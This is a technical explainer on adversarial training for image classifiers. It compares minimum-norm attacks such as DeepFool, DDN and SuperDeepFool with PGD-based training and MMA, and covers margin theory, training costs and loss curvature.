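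| Attack | Median, Mądry network | Median, Rony network | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.031 | 0.043 | 24 and 31 |
| FAB | 0.025 | 0.038 | 100 |
| FMN | 0.024 | 0.035 | 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.019 | 0.027 | 33 and 46 |

This table's columns for the two networks are probably swapped. Pintor and colleagues reported median FMN perturbations of 0.032 to 0.034 on the network from Mądry and colleagues and 0.024 on the one from Rony and colleagues, which matches the table if the columns are reversed. It would also be odd for a network trained against L-infinity attacks to be the less robust of the two under L-infinity. Either way, the attacks rank the same, and SuperDeepFool's perturbations are about a fifth smaller than FMN's. That difference is larger than under L2, but it was measured on only two networks, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues leave a fuller evaluation to future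 work.

### What the attacks guarantee

These attacks give only an upper bound on the margin. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. SuperDeepFool has separate convergence results for its two kinds of step, but none for the combination.

Even a point that meets both optimality conditions may not be the minimum. In the two-input example, the point (1, −0.5) lies exactly on the boundary, and the gradient there, (−2, 1), is parallel to the perturbation. But the point's distance from the origin is 1.12, which is 62% more than the margin. An attack that checked only these two conditions would accept this point.

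The error can be large. On the robust MNIST network where ALMA found a median of 1.26, DeepFool's median was 5.31, and the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the network on fewer than 5% of the images. Using DeepFool alone would have overestimated the typical margin by a factor of more than four. Each successful attack gives an upper limit on an image's margin, so the best available estimate is the smallest perturbation that any of them finds. No attack scored 100% in AttackBench, so none was always the best.

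## How is a network trained on minimum-norm examples?

Minimum-norm training keeps the outer loop of PGD training and changes only the way it produces the examples. One update goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels.
2. With the weights fixed, run a minimum-norm attack on each image to get a perturbation δ.
3. If δ is longer than the training cap $c$, a maximum length that the developer chooses in advance, shrink it to length $c$.
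4. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the perturbed images, using their true labels.
5. With the perturbed images now fixed, take a step on the weights that lowers this loss.

Under L2, step 3 is a simple rescaling:

$$\delta \leftarrow \min\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)\delta$$

*Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025) uses the same formula to keep DeepFool's perturbations within an attack budget.

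Step 2 works with any minimum-norm attack that is fast enough, though data other than images may require changes to the attack. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) applies DeepFool to signals on a car's internal network to find the smallest change that gets false data past a detector. Gradients can explode in recurrent networks, which process signals in sequence, so this version limits gradients to between −0.95 and 0.95 and halves every step. Training such a detector on DeepFool examples would probably require similar limits.

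### What the network trains on

The example that reaches step 4 is not always on the decision boundary. With a cap of 1, there are four cases:

| Image | Result of the attack | Training example |
|---|---|---|
| Already misclassified | no change needed | the clean image |
| Margin of 0.3 | perturbation of length 0.3 | a point on the boundary |
| Margin of 1.8 | perturbation of length 1.8 | a point at distance 1, short of the boundary |
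| Attack fails | none | the clean image, in DDN training |

The last row follows Ding and colleagues, who report that the DDN attack returns the clean image when it finds no adversarial example, and that the network then trains on that image. This rule is slightly odd, because an image gets no perturbation if the attack fails, but the largest perturbation allowed if the attack succeeds only at a great distance. Their own method, MMA, leaves failed attacks out of its adversarial loss. The rule probably matters little, because DDN rarely fails. With 100 steps, it fooled normally trained networks on all 1,000 test images from both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A hundred increases of 5% would take ε from 1 to about 131, more than twice the largest possible L2 distance between two CIFAR-10 images, so the attack is unlikely to fail because ε is too small.

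When an example's margin exceeds the cap, minimum-norm training comes close to PGD training. For one input to the linear classifier with weights (3, 4), the smallest perturbation is (−1.2, −1.6), and a cap of 1 shortens it to (−0.6, −0.8). A fixed-budget attack with ε = 1 gives the same perturbation. In a neural network, the two perturbations can differ in direction, but both have length 1 and neither fools the network. The cap therefore determines how much of the training takes place at the decision boundary. If it is smaller than every margin, the method is roughly PGD training with ε equal to the cap.

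DeepFool and SuperDeepFool complicate the first row of the table. Both look for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. They may therefore move a misclassified image into its true class, where it is of little use for training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues do not say how they handle these images in training, or what they train on if the attack runs out of iterations before it succeeds.

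Some independent evidence supports giving smaller perturbations to images near the boundary. *Robust Alignment* (2026) varied the size of the perturbations for these images separately during adversarial training. Reducing them had almost no effect on robustness, and a suitable size improved clean accuracy.

### Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples

The paper that introduced DeepFool included a simple form of this training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained two MNIST networks and two CIFAR-10 networks for five extra epochs (passes through the training set) at half the previous learning rate. They used only perturbed images and did not cap the perturbations. They used the same training data in all five epochs, which suggests that they computed the perturbations once, against the original network. The algorithm above computes them against the current network at every update.

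For comparison, they fine-tuned copies of the networks on FGSM examples and on clean images. They measured robustness as the average ratio of the length of DeepFool's perturbation to the length of the image. Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples raised this ratio by 50% on the MNIST networks and by about 40% on the larger CIFAR-10 network, a Network in Network (NIN), from 2.3% to about 3.2%. Fine-tuning on FGSM examples sometimes lowered robustness.

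It also raised the test error on clean images, while the DeepFool examples lowered it slightly:

| Network | Test error after clean images | After DeepFool examples | After FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The FGSM perturbations were much larger, because the experimenters had chosen an ε that fooled each network on 90% of the images. They suspected that the size was to blame and tested this by multiplying DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and 3 before fine-tuning. The larger perturbations produced less robust networks. On MNIST, a large enough perturbation can turn a 1 into something that a person would read as a 7, so training the network to call it a 1 teaches it the wrong label.

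This supports the idea that perturbation size matters, but the robustness gains are uncertain. DeepFool both produced the training examples and measured the result, and it can greatly overestimate the margins of robust networks. In the same paper, measuring robustness with FGSM, a weaker attack, exaggerated the benefit of fine-tuning on FGSM examples and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected. The experiment also predates PGD training, so it shows only that small DeepFool perturbations worked better than large FGSM ones.

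### The DDN and SuperDeepFool recipes

Rony and colleagues ran 100 steps of DDN on every image at every update and computed the loss only on the resulting examples. On MNIST, they set the cap at 2.4 and trained a small convolutional network for 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, then for 20 epochs at 0.001. On CIFAR-10, they set the cap at 1. They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet (WRN-28-10) for 200 epochs on clean images, then for 30 epochs on DDN examples at the final learning rate of the clean phase, 0.0008.

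They used a similar approach for a 2018 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. The code in *avc nips 2018* starts with another image network, a ResNeXt-50 already trained on ImageNet. It then trains the network on DDN examples from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, again with a cap of 1.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained the same Wide ResNet design on CIFAR-10, also for 200 clean epochs. They then trained it for 60 epochs on SuperDeepFool examples capped at 2.6, limiting the attack to six iterations. This limit should seldom matter, since they found that the attack usually succeeds in fewer than five or six. They added no further regularisation because they wanted to compare attacks rather than complete training methods.

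The SuperDeepFool paper describes its procedure as similar to that of Rony and colleagues, but it has twice as many adversarial epochs and a cap 2.6 times as large. The cap is closer to the 2.4 that Rony and colleagues used for MNIST. If the SuperDeepFool network is more robust than the DDN network, the reason could be the attack, the cap or the longer training.

The cap probably matters. At the end of DDN training, the attacks found no adversarial perturbation of length 1 or less for about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images. If the same was true of the training images, the cap was by then shortening a large share of the examples, and for those images the method resembled PGD training with ε = 1. The SuperDeepFool network's median margin, as measured by SuperDeepFool, was also about 1, so a cap of 2.6 would have shortened far fewer examples. In that respect, the SuperDeepFool recipe is closer to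 pure training on the boundary.

### What the training costs

Older minimum-norm attacks were too slow for this kind of training. By Rony and colleagues' timings on a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, the full Carlini–Wagner attack would take about 25 hours to perturb the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, even for a small network. DDN with 100 steps would take about four minutes. For an ImageNet network, DDN would still need nearly seven days per million images in each epoch.

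DDN still takes much more computation than PGD. A PGD update with 7 to 10 attack steps takes 8 to 11 forward-and-backward passes, while a DDN update takes 101, roughly 9 to 13 times as many.

Each of SuperDeepFool's six iterations contains a complete run of DeepFool, so they are not comparable with six PGD steps. Based on the running times that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report, the whole attack takes about as long as 24 to 31 steps of DDN. A training update would then require the same computation as 25 to 32 passes, three to four times as much as an update with 7-step PGD.

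The difference looks smaller over the whole training run, because the minimum-norm recipes have few adversarial epochs. The table compares them with the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10. For PGD training, it assumes 80,000 updates, the schedule that Ding and colleagues attribute to Mądry and colleagues, with batches of 128 images.

| | DDN | SuperDeepFool | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
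| Cap or budget | 1.0 (L2) | 2.6 (L2) | 8/255 (L-infinity) |
| Attack per update | 100 steps | up to 6 iterations | 7 steps |
| Clean epochs | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Adversarial epochs | 30 | 60 | about 205 |
| Passes per update | 101 | about 25–32 | 8 |
| Total passes per image | about 3,200 | about 1,700–2,100 | about 1,600 |

By this estimate, the DDN recipe takes about twice as much computation in total as PGD training, and the SuperDeepFool recipe takes only slightly more than PGD training. The estimate is rough because the networks also differ in size. The PGD-trained network has five residual blocks in each group, while the other two have four.

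DDN may not need all 100 steps, since it gets close to its final perturbation size much sooner. Rony and colleagues do not report training with fewer steps, so it is unclear how much this would reduce robustness.

Fixed-budget training now also takes less computation. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a single attack step per update and reports higher accuracy under 10-step PGD than some multi-step methods, with about a tenth of the computation. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) runs PGD on only part of each batch. One version selects the images whose true-class logit is only slightly above the highest wrong-class logit. Computing this gap takes one forward pass, whereas minimum-norm training runs a full attack on every image to estimate its distance from the boundary.

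### Starting from a network trained on clean images

Rony and colleagues say they used 200 clean epochs on CIFAR-10 to reduce training time. Using DDN examples for all 230 epochs would have required about 23,000 passes per image, seven times as many as their actual schedule.

Minimum-norm training does not strictly need this warm start, and Rony and colleagues mention none for MNIST. An untrained network with ten classes gets about 90% of images wrong, and the smallest perturbation for each of those is zero. Training from scratch would therefore begin mostly on clean images, and nonzero perturbations would appear as the network learned to classify them correctly.

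PGD training has no such gradual start, which can be a problem at large ε. When Ding and colleagues trained a network with PGD on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity ε of 24/255, its clean accuracy was 10.9%, barely above chance. When they raised ε steadily from zero over 50 epochs, clean accuracy reached 58.4%. In DDN training, the perturbations grow without a schedule. A Wide ResNet trained on clean images had a median margin of about 0.12, so the first perturbations after the warm start were mostly far smaller than the cap. The DDN-trained network had a median margin of 0.82.

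The warm start could also help to preserve clean accuracy, since thirty epochs at a low learning rate may leave the weights fairly close to where clean training put them. But it can't fully explain the high clean accuracy of DDN-trained networks. On MNIST, where Rony and colleagues mention no warm start, their network also had higher clean accuracy than the PGD-trained one (99.0% versus 98.5%).

A short adversarial phase could also improve robustness. The code page for locuslab's *robust overfitting* reports that PGD training can run too long. After the first cut in the learning rate, the error on attacked test images starts to rise, and stopping one epoch after the cut often gives the best result. The DDN recipe's adversarial phase has only 30 epochs, at a low learning rate, while the PGD schedule has about 205. Some of DDN's advantage over PGD training might come from stopping earlier.

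A fairer test would fine-tune two copies of the same clean Wide ResNet for 30 epochs each, one on DDN examples and the other on L2 PGD examples with ε = 1. Neither Rony and colleagues nor Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report this comparison.

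## Why train on the decision boundary?

Minimum-norm training is based on the idea that lowering the loss at the nearest point on the decision boundary pushes the boundary away from the image. Rony and colleagues offered this only as an intuition for DDN training. Ding and colleagues, working at the same time, proved a version of it and used the result to develop max-margin adversarial (MMA) training.

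### Why lowering the loss widens the margin

Let $m(\delta, \theta)$ be the logit margin loss of an image under perturbation δ, for a network with weights θ, and let $\delta^*$ be the shortest successful perturbation, whose length is the margin $d$. A change in the weights moves the boundary, so $\delta^*$ moves too, and the derivation has to account for both. Under the L2 norm it takes three steps:

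1. $\delta^*$ stays on the boundary as the weights change, so $m(\delta^*(\theta), \theta) = 0$ throughout. Differentiating gives $\nabla_\theta m + (\partial \delta^*/\partial\theta)^\top \nabla_\delta m = 0$. If the new weights lower the loss at the old $\delta^*$, then $\delta^*$ has to move to a place where the loss is higher by the same amount.
2. The shortest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Along it, the loss rises by $\|\nabla_\delta m\|_2$ per unit of distance.
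3. For small changes, only movement along $\delta^*$ alters its length. Sideways movement does not.

Dividing the change in loss by the slope therefore gives the change in the margin:

$$\nabla_\theta d = -\frac{\nabla_\theta m(\delta^*, \theta)}{\|\nabla_\delta m(\delta^*, \theta)\|_2}$$

The gradient of the margin is a negative multiple of the gradient of the loss at $\delta^*$, so a step that lowers the loss there also widens the margin. For other smooth norms, only the constant differs. (Ding and colleagues print the constant without its minus sign, but their conclusion requires one.)

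We can check the formula on the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and a score of 10, which has a margin of 10/5 = 2. Raising the bias by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.1 everywhere, and the slope is 5, so the formula predicts that the margin grows by 0.1/5 = 0.02. The exact new margin is 10.1/5 = 2.02, as predicted.

Earlier methods estimated the margin from the gradient at the clean image and tried to increase that estimate. According to Ding and colleagues, none of these methods achieved strong robustness, because local information is often inaccurate farther from the image. Ding and colleagues' formula instead uses the gradient at the decision boundary.

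### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that $\delta^*$ is unique. For $\delta^*$ to move smoothly with the weights, it also assumes that the norm and the loss are twice continuously differentiable near $\delta^*$ and that a certain matrix of derivatives has full rank. ReLU networks and the L-infinity norm can violate the differentiability condition because both have kinks.

For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues prove a weaker result. In a ball around the image with a radius equal to the margin, the network is right everywhere except at $\delta^*$, where the ball touches the boundary. A small enough change to the weights that lowers the loss at $\delta^*$ makes the network right throughout the ball, so the margin increases.

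This argument still requires $\delta^*$ to be unique. If the ball touches the boundary at two points, lowering the loss at one can raise it at the other, and the margin may shrink. The theorem also covers one image at a time, while a training step averages the gradients of a whole batch, so a step that widens the average margin can narrow the margins of some images.

### What PGD training does to the margin

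Ding and colleagues used the same approach to analyse training at a fixed ε. Suppose a PGD update lowers the worst logit margin loss inside the ε-ball, which was ρ before the update. The points where the loss equals ρ form a surface around the image, and the update pushes this surface outwards, or at least not inwards. The effect on the margin depends on where the surface lies:

- **ε equals the margin.** Then ρ is zero, the surface is the decision boundary, and the update widens the margin.
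- **ε is below the margin.** Then ρ is negative and the surface lies between the image and the boundary. Its distance is a lower bound on the margin, and the update raises this bound.
- **ε is above the margin.** Then ρ is positive and the surface lies beyond the boundary. Its distance is an upper bound, and raising an upper bound need not widen the margin.

A one-dimensional example shows how the last case can go wrong. Suppose the loss at distance δ is $2\delta - 1$, so the margin is 0.5, and training uses ε = 1. One update might change the loss to $2\delta - 1.5$, which widens the margin to 0.75. Another might change it to $(5\delta - 2)/6$, which narrows the margin to 0.4. Both updates reduce the loss at ε from 1 to 0.5.

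A small ε also gives only a limited guarantee. An image's margin could drop from 1 to 0.6 during training with ε = 0.5 without violating the theorem, since only the bound has to rise. These results are for the logit margin loss. Ding and colleagues extend only the small-ε case to cross-entropy, the usual loss in PGD training, and the extension is approximate.

### Which inputs get the training effort

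The two methods also weight images differently. For example, if a two-class linear classifier's weight vector has an L2 norm of 4, its score changes by 4 per unit of distance. If a positive score $f$ is correct, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-f})$. Its gradient is the gradient of the score multiplied by $-1/(1 + e^{f})$. The size of this factor is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class, and it scales the example's contribution to the weight update.

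PGD training with ε = 0.5 lowers every score by 2. Minimum-norm training with a cap of 1 lowers each correct score to zero, but by no more than 4.

| Input | Clean score | PGD: loss | PGD: gradient weight | Minimum-norm: loss | Minimum-norm: gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified, 0.2 past the boundary | −0.8 | 2.86 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| Margin 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.46 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
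| Margin 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Margin 1.5 | 6.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

PGD training gives the fragile input, with a margin of 0.2, about 4.6 times as much weight as the comfortable one, with a margin of 0.9. Minimum-norm training weights them equally, so compared with PGD training it shifts weight from fragile inputs to comfortable ones. This is perhaps the opposite of what one would expect from a method that looks for the smallest perturbation.

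Whether this is a good trade depends on the goal. If only robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 matters, the input with a margin of 0.9 is already robust, and widening its margin gains nothing. If all perturbation sizes matter, an extra 0.1 of margin is worth the same on either input, because the area under the robustness curve equals the average margin. For the earlier four images, with margins of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.1, the average is 0.475, and so is the area, 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.5. MMA training tries to increase this area rather than robust accuracy at a single ε, as PGD training does.

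A large gradient weight also does not guarantee a wider margin. If training halves all the weights and the bias of the linear classifier, the boundary stays where it is, but the fragile input's score under PGD goes from −1.2 to −0.6 and its loss falls from 1.46 to 1.04. PGD training can therefore lower the loss on a fragile input without making it more robust. On the boundary, the score stays at zero after rescaling, so training can lower the loss there below 0.69 only by moving the boundary.

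The same effect might explain why PGD training from scratch failed at an L-infinity ε of 24/255. If ε exceeds nearly every margin, training can easily lower the loss by making the logits almost the same for every image. That network's accuracy was between 8% and 11% on clean images and at every attack size tested, as expected if it gave nearly all images the same label.

Ding and colleagues tracked margins on CIFAR-10 under L2 for two networks, one trained by PGD with ε = 2.5 and the other by MMA with a maximum margin of 3. After every epoch, they measured the margins by running 1,000 steps of DDN on 500 training images. Both methods widened the average margin, but at the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 in the PGD-trained network, compared with 20.4% in the MMA-trained one. Other margins in the PGD-trained network had grown beyond 2.5.

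PGD training left more images fragile, even though the logistic example suggests it should put more weight on them. The upper-bound result may explain this, because much of that weight falls on points well past the boundary. But an ε of 2.5 is five times the usual L2 budget, which makes this problem unusually severe. Misclassified images also have a margin of zero, so part of the gap may reflect lower training accuracy. A comparison at ε = 0.5 or 1 would be more informative.

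### The MMA algorithm

MMA's objective has one term for the images that the network classifies correctly and another for those it gets wrong:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{correct}} \max\{0,\ d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i, y_i)\} + \beta \sum_{\text{wrong}} J_\theta(x_j, y_j)$$

Here $J$ is an ordinary classification loss on the clean image, and β balances the two terms. The first term widens each margin until it reaches $d_{\max}$, the largest margin the method aims for. A support vector machine, the classic margin-based classifier, maximises the smallest margin in the training set, whereas MMA maximises the average. *Does simple trump complex* (2025) compares two similar methods, which combine an ordinary loss with a term that widens margins up to a chosen minimum.

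To find $\delta^*$, Ding and colleagues use an attack they call Adaptive Norm PGD (AN-PGD). It works like this:

1. Run PGD with an initial ε. On CIFAR-10 this takes 10 steps.
2. Keep the direction of the resulting perturbation and ignore its length.
3. If the network still classifies the perturbed image correctly, search outwards along this direction for the boundary. Otherwise, search inwards. Ten rounds of bisection, each of which halves the interval, find the crossing point.
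4. Store the length of the result as the initial ε for the same image in the next epoch.

In the earlier two-input example, the true margin is 0.690. Starting from ε = 0.5, PGD reaches (0.306, 0.395), which the network still classifies correctly. Searching outwards then reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.694. If the network did not change, the next epoch would start from ε = 0.694 and reach the boundary at 0.690. The stored lengths let the attack improve its direction from one epoch to the next, as long as the boundary moves slowly. Unlike DDN, AN-PGD also works under L-infinity.

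The logit margin loss turned out to be unstable in training, because its gradient jumps whenever a different wrong class takes the lead. Ding and colleagues replace its maximum with a smooth version, the soft logit margin loss:

$$m_{\text{soft}}(x, y) = \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{f_j(x)} - f_y(x)$$

The soft loss is never smaller than the logit margin loss and exceeds it by at most $\log(K-1)$, or 2.2 with ten classes. The attack stops where the soft loss is zero, which is therefore at or slightly before the real boundary. The true class has a probability of exactly one half there, so every such example has a cross-entropy of 0.69 and a gradient weight of 0.5 for any number of classes, as in the logistic example. The gradients of cross-entropy and the soft loss point in the same direction, so the weight update can use cross-entropy.

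In each batch, MMA separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones. Misclassified images contribute their full clean cross-entropy. Correctly classified images contribute one third of their clean loss, plus two thirds of the loss at $\delta^*$ if $\delta^*$ is shorter than $d_{\max}$. When $\delta^*$ is longer, MMA drops the adversarial term, whereas DDN and SuperDeepFool training would shorten the perturbation to the cap and keep training on it.

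One update needs about 15 forward-and-backward passes on CIFAR-10, assuming a forward pass is a third of the work. This is about twice the computation of 7-step PGD and far less than that of 100-step DDN.

MMA departs from the theorem by leaving out one factor. To follow the gradient of the average margin exactly, training would have to divide each image's gradient by the slope of its loss at the boundary. Without this division, each gradient still points in the right direction for its own image, but images with steep losses count for more than the objective implies.

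### Why MMA needs a clean loss

The objective has no clean loss for correctly classified images. Ding and colleagues added one because networks trained without it had very flat losses around each image, which made PGD worse at finding $\delta^*$. They compared two CIFAR-10 networks with $d_{\max}$ = 32/255 under L-infinity attacks of 8/255. The last column adds transfer attacks, which use perturbations computed on other networks.

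| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, direct PGD only | With transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra clean loss | 86.1% | 53.7% | 46.3% |
| With it | 84.4% | 50.2% | 47.2% |

The extra clean loss slightly raises robustness when the evaluation includes transfer attacks, but seems to reduce it under direct attacks alone. Clean accuracy falls, even though the change puts more emphasis on clean images. Ding and colleagues explain that steeper losses make the training attack stronger, so the network gets more robustness training.

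If an attack succeeds more often when it uses perturbations from other networks, misleading gradients are usually the cause. Ding and colleagues doubt this is the case here. They ran SPSA, an attack that needs no access to gradients, on 100 test images, and it found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. Still, 100 images is a small sample, and the remaining 3-point gap with the clean loss suggests the training attack does not always find the nearest boundary point.

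### Is the nearest adversarial example the best one to train on?

PGD looks for the perturbation with the highest loss. An example on the decision boundary has only moderate loss, so it may give a weaker training signal, though a higher learning rate can compensate for the smaller gradient. A more serious difference is that minimum-norm training reaches larger distances only as the margin grows. An input with a margin of 0.2 produces no example at distance 0.5 until its margin reaches 0.5, whereas PGD training uses examples at that distance from the start.

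The DDN experiments suggest that the signal is strong enough in practice, since thirty epochs of DDN training raised the median margin on CIFAR-10 almost sevenfold. They do not show whether examples beyond the decision boundary would have worked better.

The theorem also assumes that the attack finds the true minimum. If it stops at a more distant part of the boundary, the update may leave the nearest part unchanged. In the two-input example, lowering the loss only around the more distant boundary point, (1, −0.5), would not move the nearest one. This is a reason to train with DDN or SuperDeepFool instead of plain DeepFool.

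PGD training has a similar problem, and cross-entropy can make it worse. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with three classes, whose logits are $(-x_2,\ -x_1,\ x_1)$. At the input (0, −1), the logits are (1, 0, 0), and the first class is correct. With an L2 budget of 0.8, the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy is (0, 0.8), which gives logits of (0.2, 0, 0) and leaves the prediction correct. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) has the same length and gives about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the classifier wrongly predicts the third class.

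The cross-entropy is 0.97 for the failed attack and 0.92 for the successful one, because the failed attack spreads probability over both wrong classes. A perfect fixed-budget attack on cross-entropy therefore misses an adversarial example at (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.71, that a perfect minimum-norm attack would find. This is a problem with cross-entropy rather than with fixed budgets, since PGD can maximise the difference between logits instead. The minimum-norm attack DDN also follows cross-entropy gradients.

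### The missing min-max guarantee

Rony and colleagues concede that DDN training "does not have the theoretical guarantees" of PGD training. They argue that PGD training also relies on approximations, because PGD does not find the true maximum of the loss, and that the two methods should therefore be compared empirically.

Mądry and colleagues were aware of this gap. They argued that even when PGD finds only a local maximum, Danskin's theorem applies to a smaller set of perturbations on which that point is the true maximum. The update then lowers the loss at that point, though perhaps not the worst-case loss over the whole ball. Liang and colleagues add that in practice people usually stop the attack early rather than try to reach the maximum.

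The guarantee is weaker than it appeared in 2018. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to how Mądry and colleagues applied Danskin's theorem. Even when the gradient is computed at an exact worst-case perturbation, a descent step can raise the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate. This can happen when perturbations tie for the worst. Suppose two perturbations have losses of $1 + u$ and $1 - 2u + v$, where $u$ and $v$ are weights that start at zero, so both losses start at 1. A gradient step on the first loss that lowers $u$ to −0.1 reduces that loss to 0.9 but raises the other, and therefore the worst-case loss, to 1.2. Lowering $v$ by 0.3 as well would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

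The margin theorem needs the same uniqueness condition. A small PGD update lowers the worst-case loss if the worst perturbation is unique and found exactly. A small minimum-norm update widens the margin under the same conditions on the shortest perturbation. Neither result covers training in practice, so the theoretical advantage of PGD training is smaller than the concession by Rony and colleagues suggests.

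Theory is also a poor guide to which method works best. Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected update, but they report that ordinary PGD training still performs better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and that current theory cannot explain why. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternating between attack and training may never converge, even for a linear classifier. Minimum-norm training alternates in the same way and has no convergence proof.

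In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) blame insufficient robustness and overfitting on the min-max formulation, in which the attack and the training step have exactly opposite goals. Minimum-norm training already departs from this formulation, since its attack minimises a distance and its training step minimises a loss.

PGD training still has one practical advantage, which is that its loss measures progress. A low loss under attack means that PGD has failed to fool the network. The loss on a minimum-norm example on the boundary stays near 0.69 or above, however wide the margin becomes, so developers have to monitor the margins instead. Ding and colleagues chose the version of each network with the largest average margin on 5,000 held-out images.

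### Does minimum-norm training flatten the loss?

The shape of the loss around each image provides another argument for minimum-norm training. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Its spectral norm is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves in any direction, so a small value means that the loss is nearly linear around the image.

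A strongly curved loss can turn upwards sooner and reach the boundary at a shorter distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, put this into a formula for a loss that is quadratic around the image. If the loss has to rise by $c$ to change the prediction, the gradient has length $g$ and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is ν, then

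$$\|\delta^*\|_2 \ \ge\ \frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{g^2}} - 1\right)$$

With $g = 1$ and $c = 1$, the guaranteed margin approaches 1 as the curvature $ν$ approaches 0. The margin is 0.73 at $ν = 1$ and 0.36 at $ν = 10$.

They also found that training on minimum-norm examples reduces curvature. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on DeepFool examples, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had a much flatter loss and flatter decision boundaries. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. Those figures rose to 61.0% and 56.9% afterwards. The small remaining gap is consistent with a nearly linear loss, on which a single step works almost as well as many.

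To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they trained networks with a direct penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 0% after normal training and 43.7% after adversarial training. Reducing curvature alone therefore produces a good part of the robustness.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured curvature in the DDN-trained and SuperDeepFool-trained networks:

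| Training | Mean gradient norm | Mean Hessian norm | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.54 | 600 | 74.0 |
| DDN | 0.91 | 2.86 | 4.32 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.38 | 0.73 | 1.66 |

The Hessian norm is about 210 times smaller after DDN training than after standard training, and about 820 times smaller after SuperDeepFool training. These factors exaggerate the change in shape, because multiplying a function by a constant multiplies its Hessian too. The last column therefore shows the Hessian norm divided by the gradient norm, a measure that Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*. By this measure, curvature fell by a factor of 17 with DDN and 45 with SuperDeepFool. The difference between these two networks is less certain, because their values are 4.32 and 1.66, with standard deviations of 2.91 and 0.86.

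Smaller gradients may account for more of the drop than the normalised figures suggest. In a ReLU network, the logits are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The Hessian of the loss at a single point then comes only from the softmax and grows with the square of the logits' gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing gradients a short distance apart, and Srinivas and colleagues used a smooth substitute for ReLU. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues mention neither adjustment. SuperDeepFool training reduced the gradient norm by a factor of 25, which would shrink the Hessian by a factor of about 625, not far from the 820-fold drop.

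The bigger gap is that the table has no PGD-trained network, so it cannot show that minimum-norm training flattens the loss more than PGD training does. PGD training certainly flattens it too. Srinivas and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, using PGD training with a small L2 ε of 0.1. They also tested a low-curvature architecture, with and without a penalty on the gradient norm:

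| Network | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy under L2 PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 16.1% |
| PGD training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 45.0% |
| Low-curvature architecture | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 17.7% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 42.7% |

The low-curvature architecture alone had almost the same normalised curvature as the PGD-trained network but was barely more robust than the standard one, because its gradients were still large. Adding the gradient penalty brought curvature well below the PGD-trained network's, but robust accuracy was also slightly lower. A flatter loss therefore does not always make a network more robust, and SuperDeepFool's lower curvature is not enough to rank it above DDN or PGD training. The difference in curvature could also be due to the two recipes' different caps and training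 lengths.

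## What other training methods use the distance to the boundary?

PGD training uses the same ε for every image, however close the image is to the decision boundary. DDN, SuperDeepFool and MMA training take that distance, or margin, into account, as do four other methods. DyART measures the margin and widens it directly. Friendly adversarial training stops the attack soon after it crosses the boundary. GAIRAT gives images near the boundary more weight in the loss. Helper-based training is meant to keep some margins from growing too large.

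### DyART: tracking the boundary

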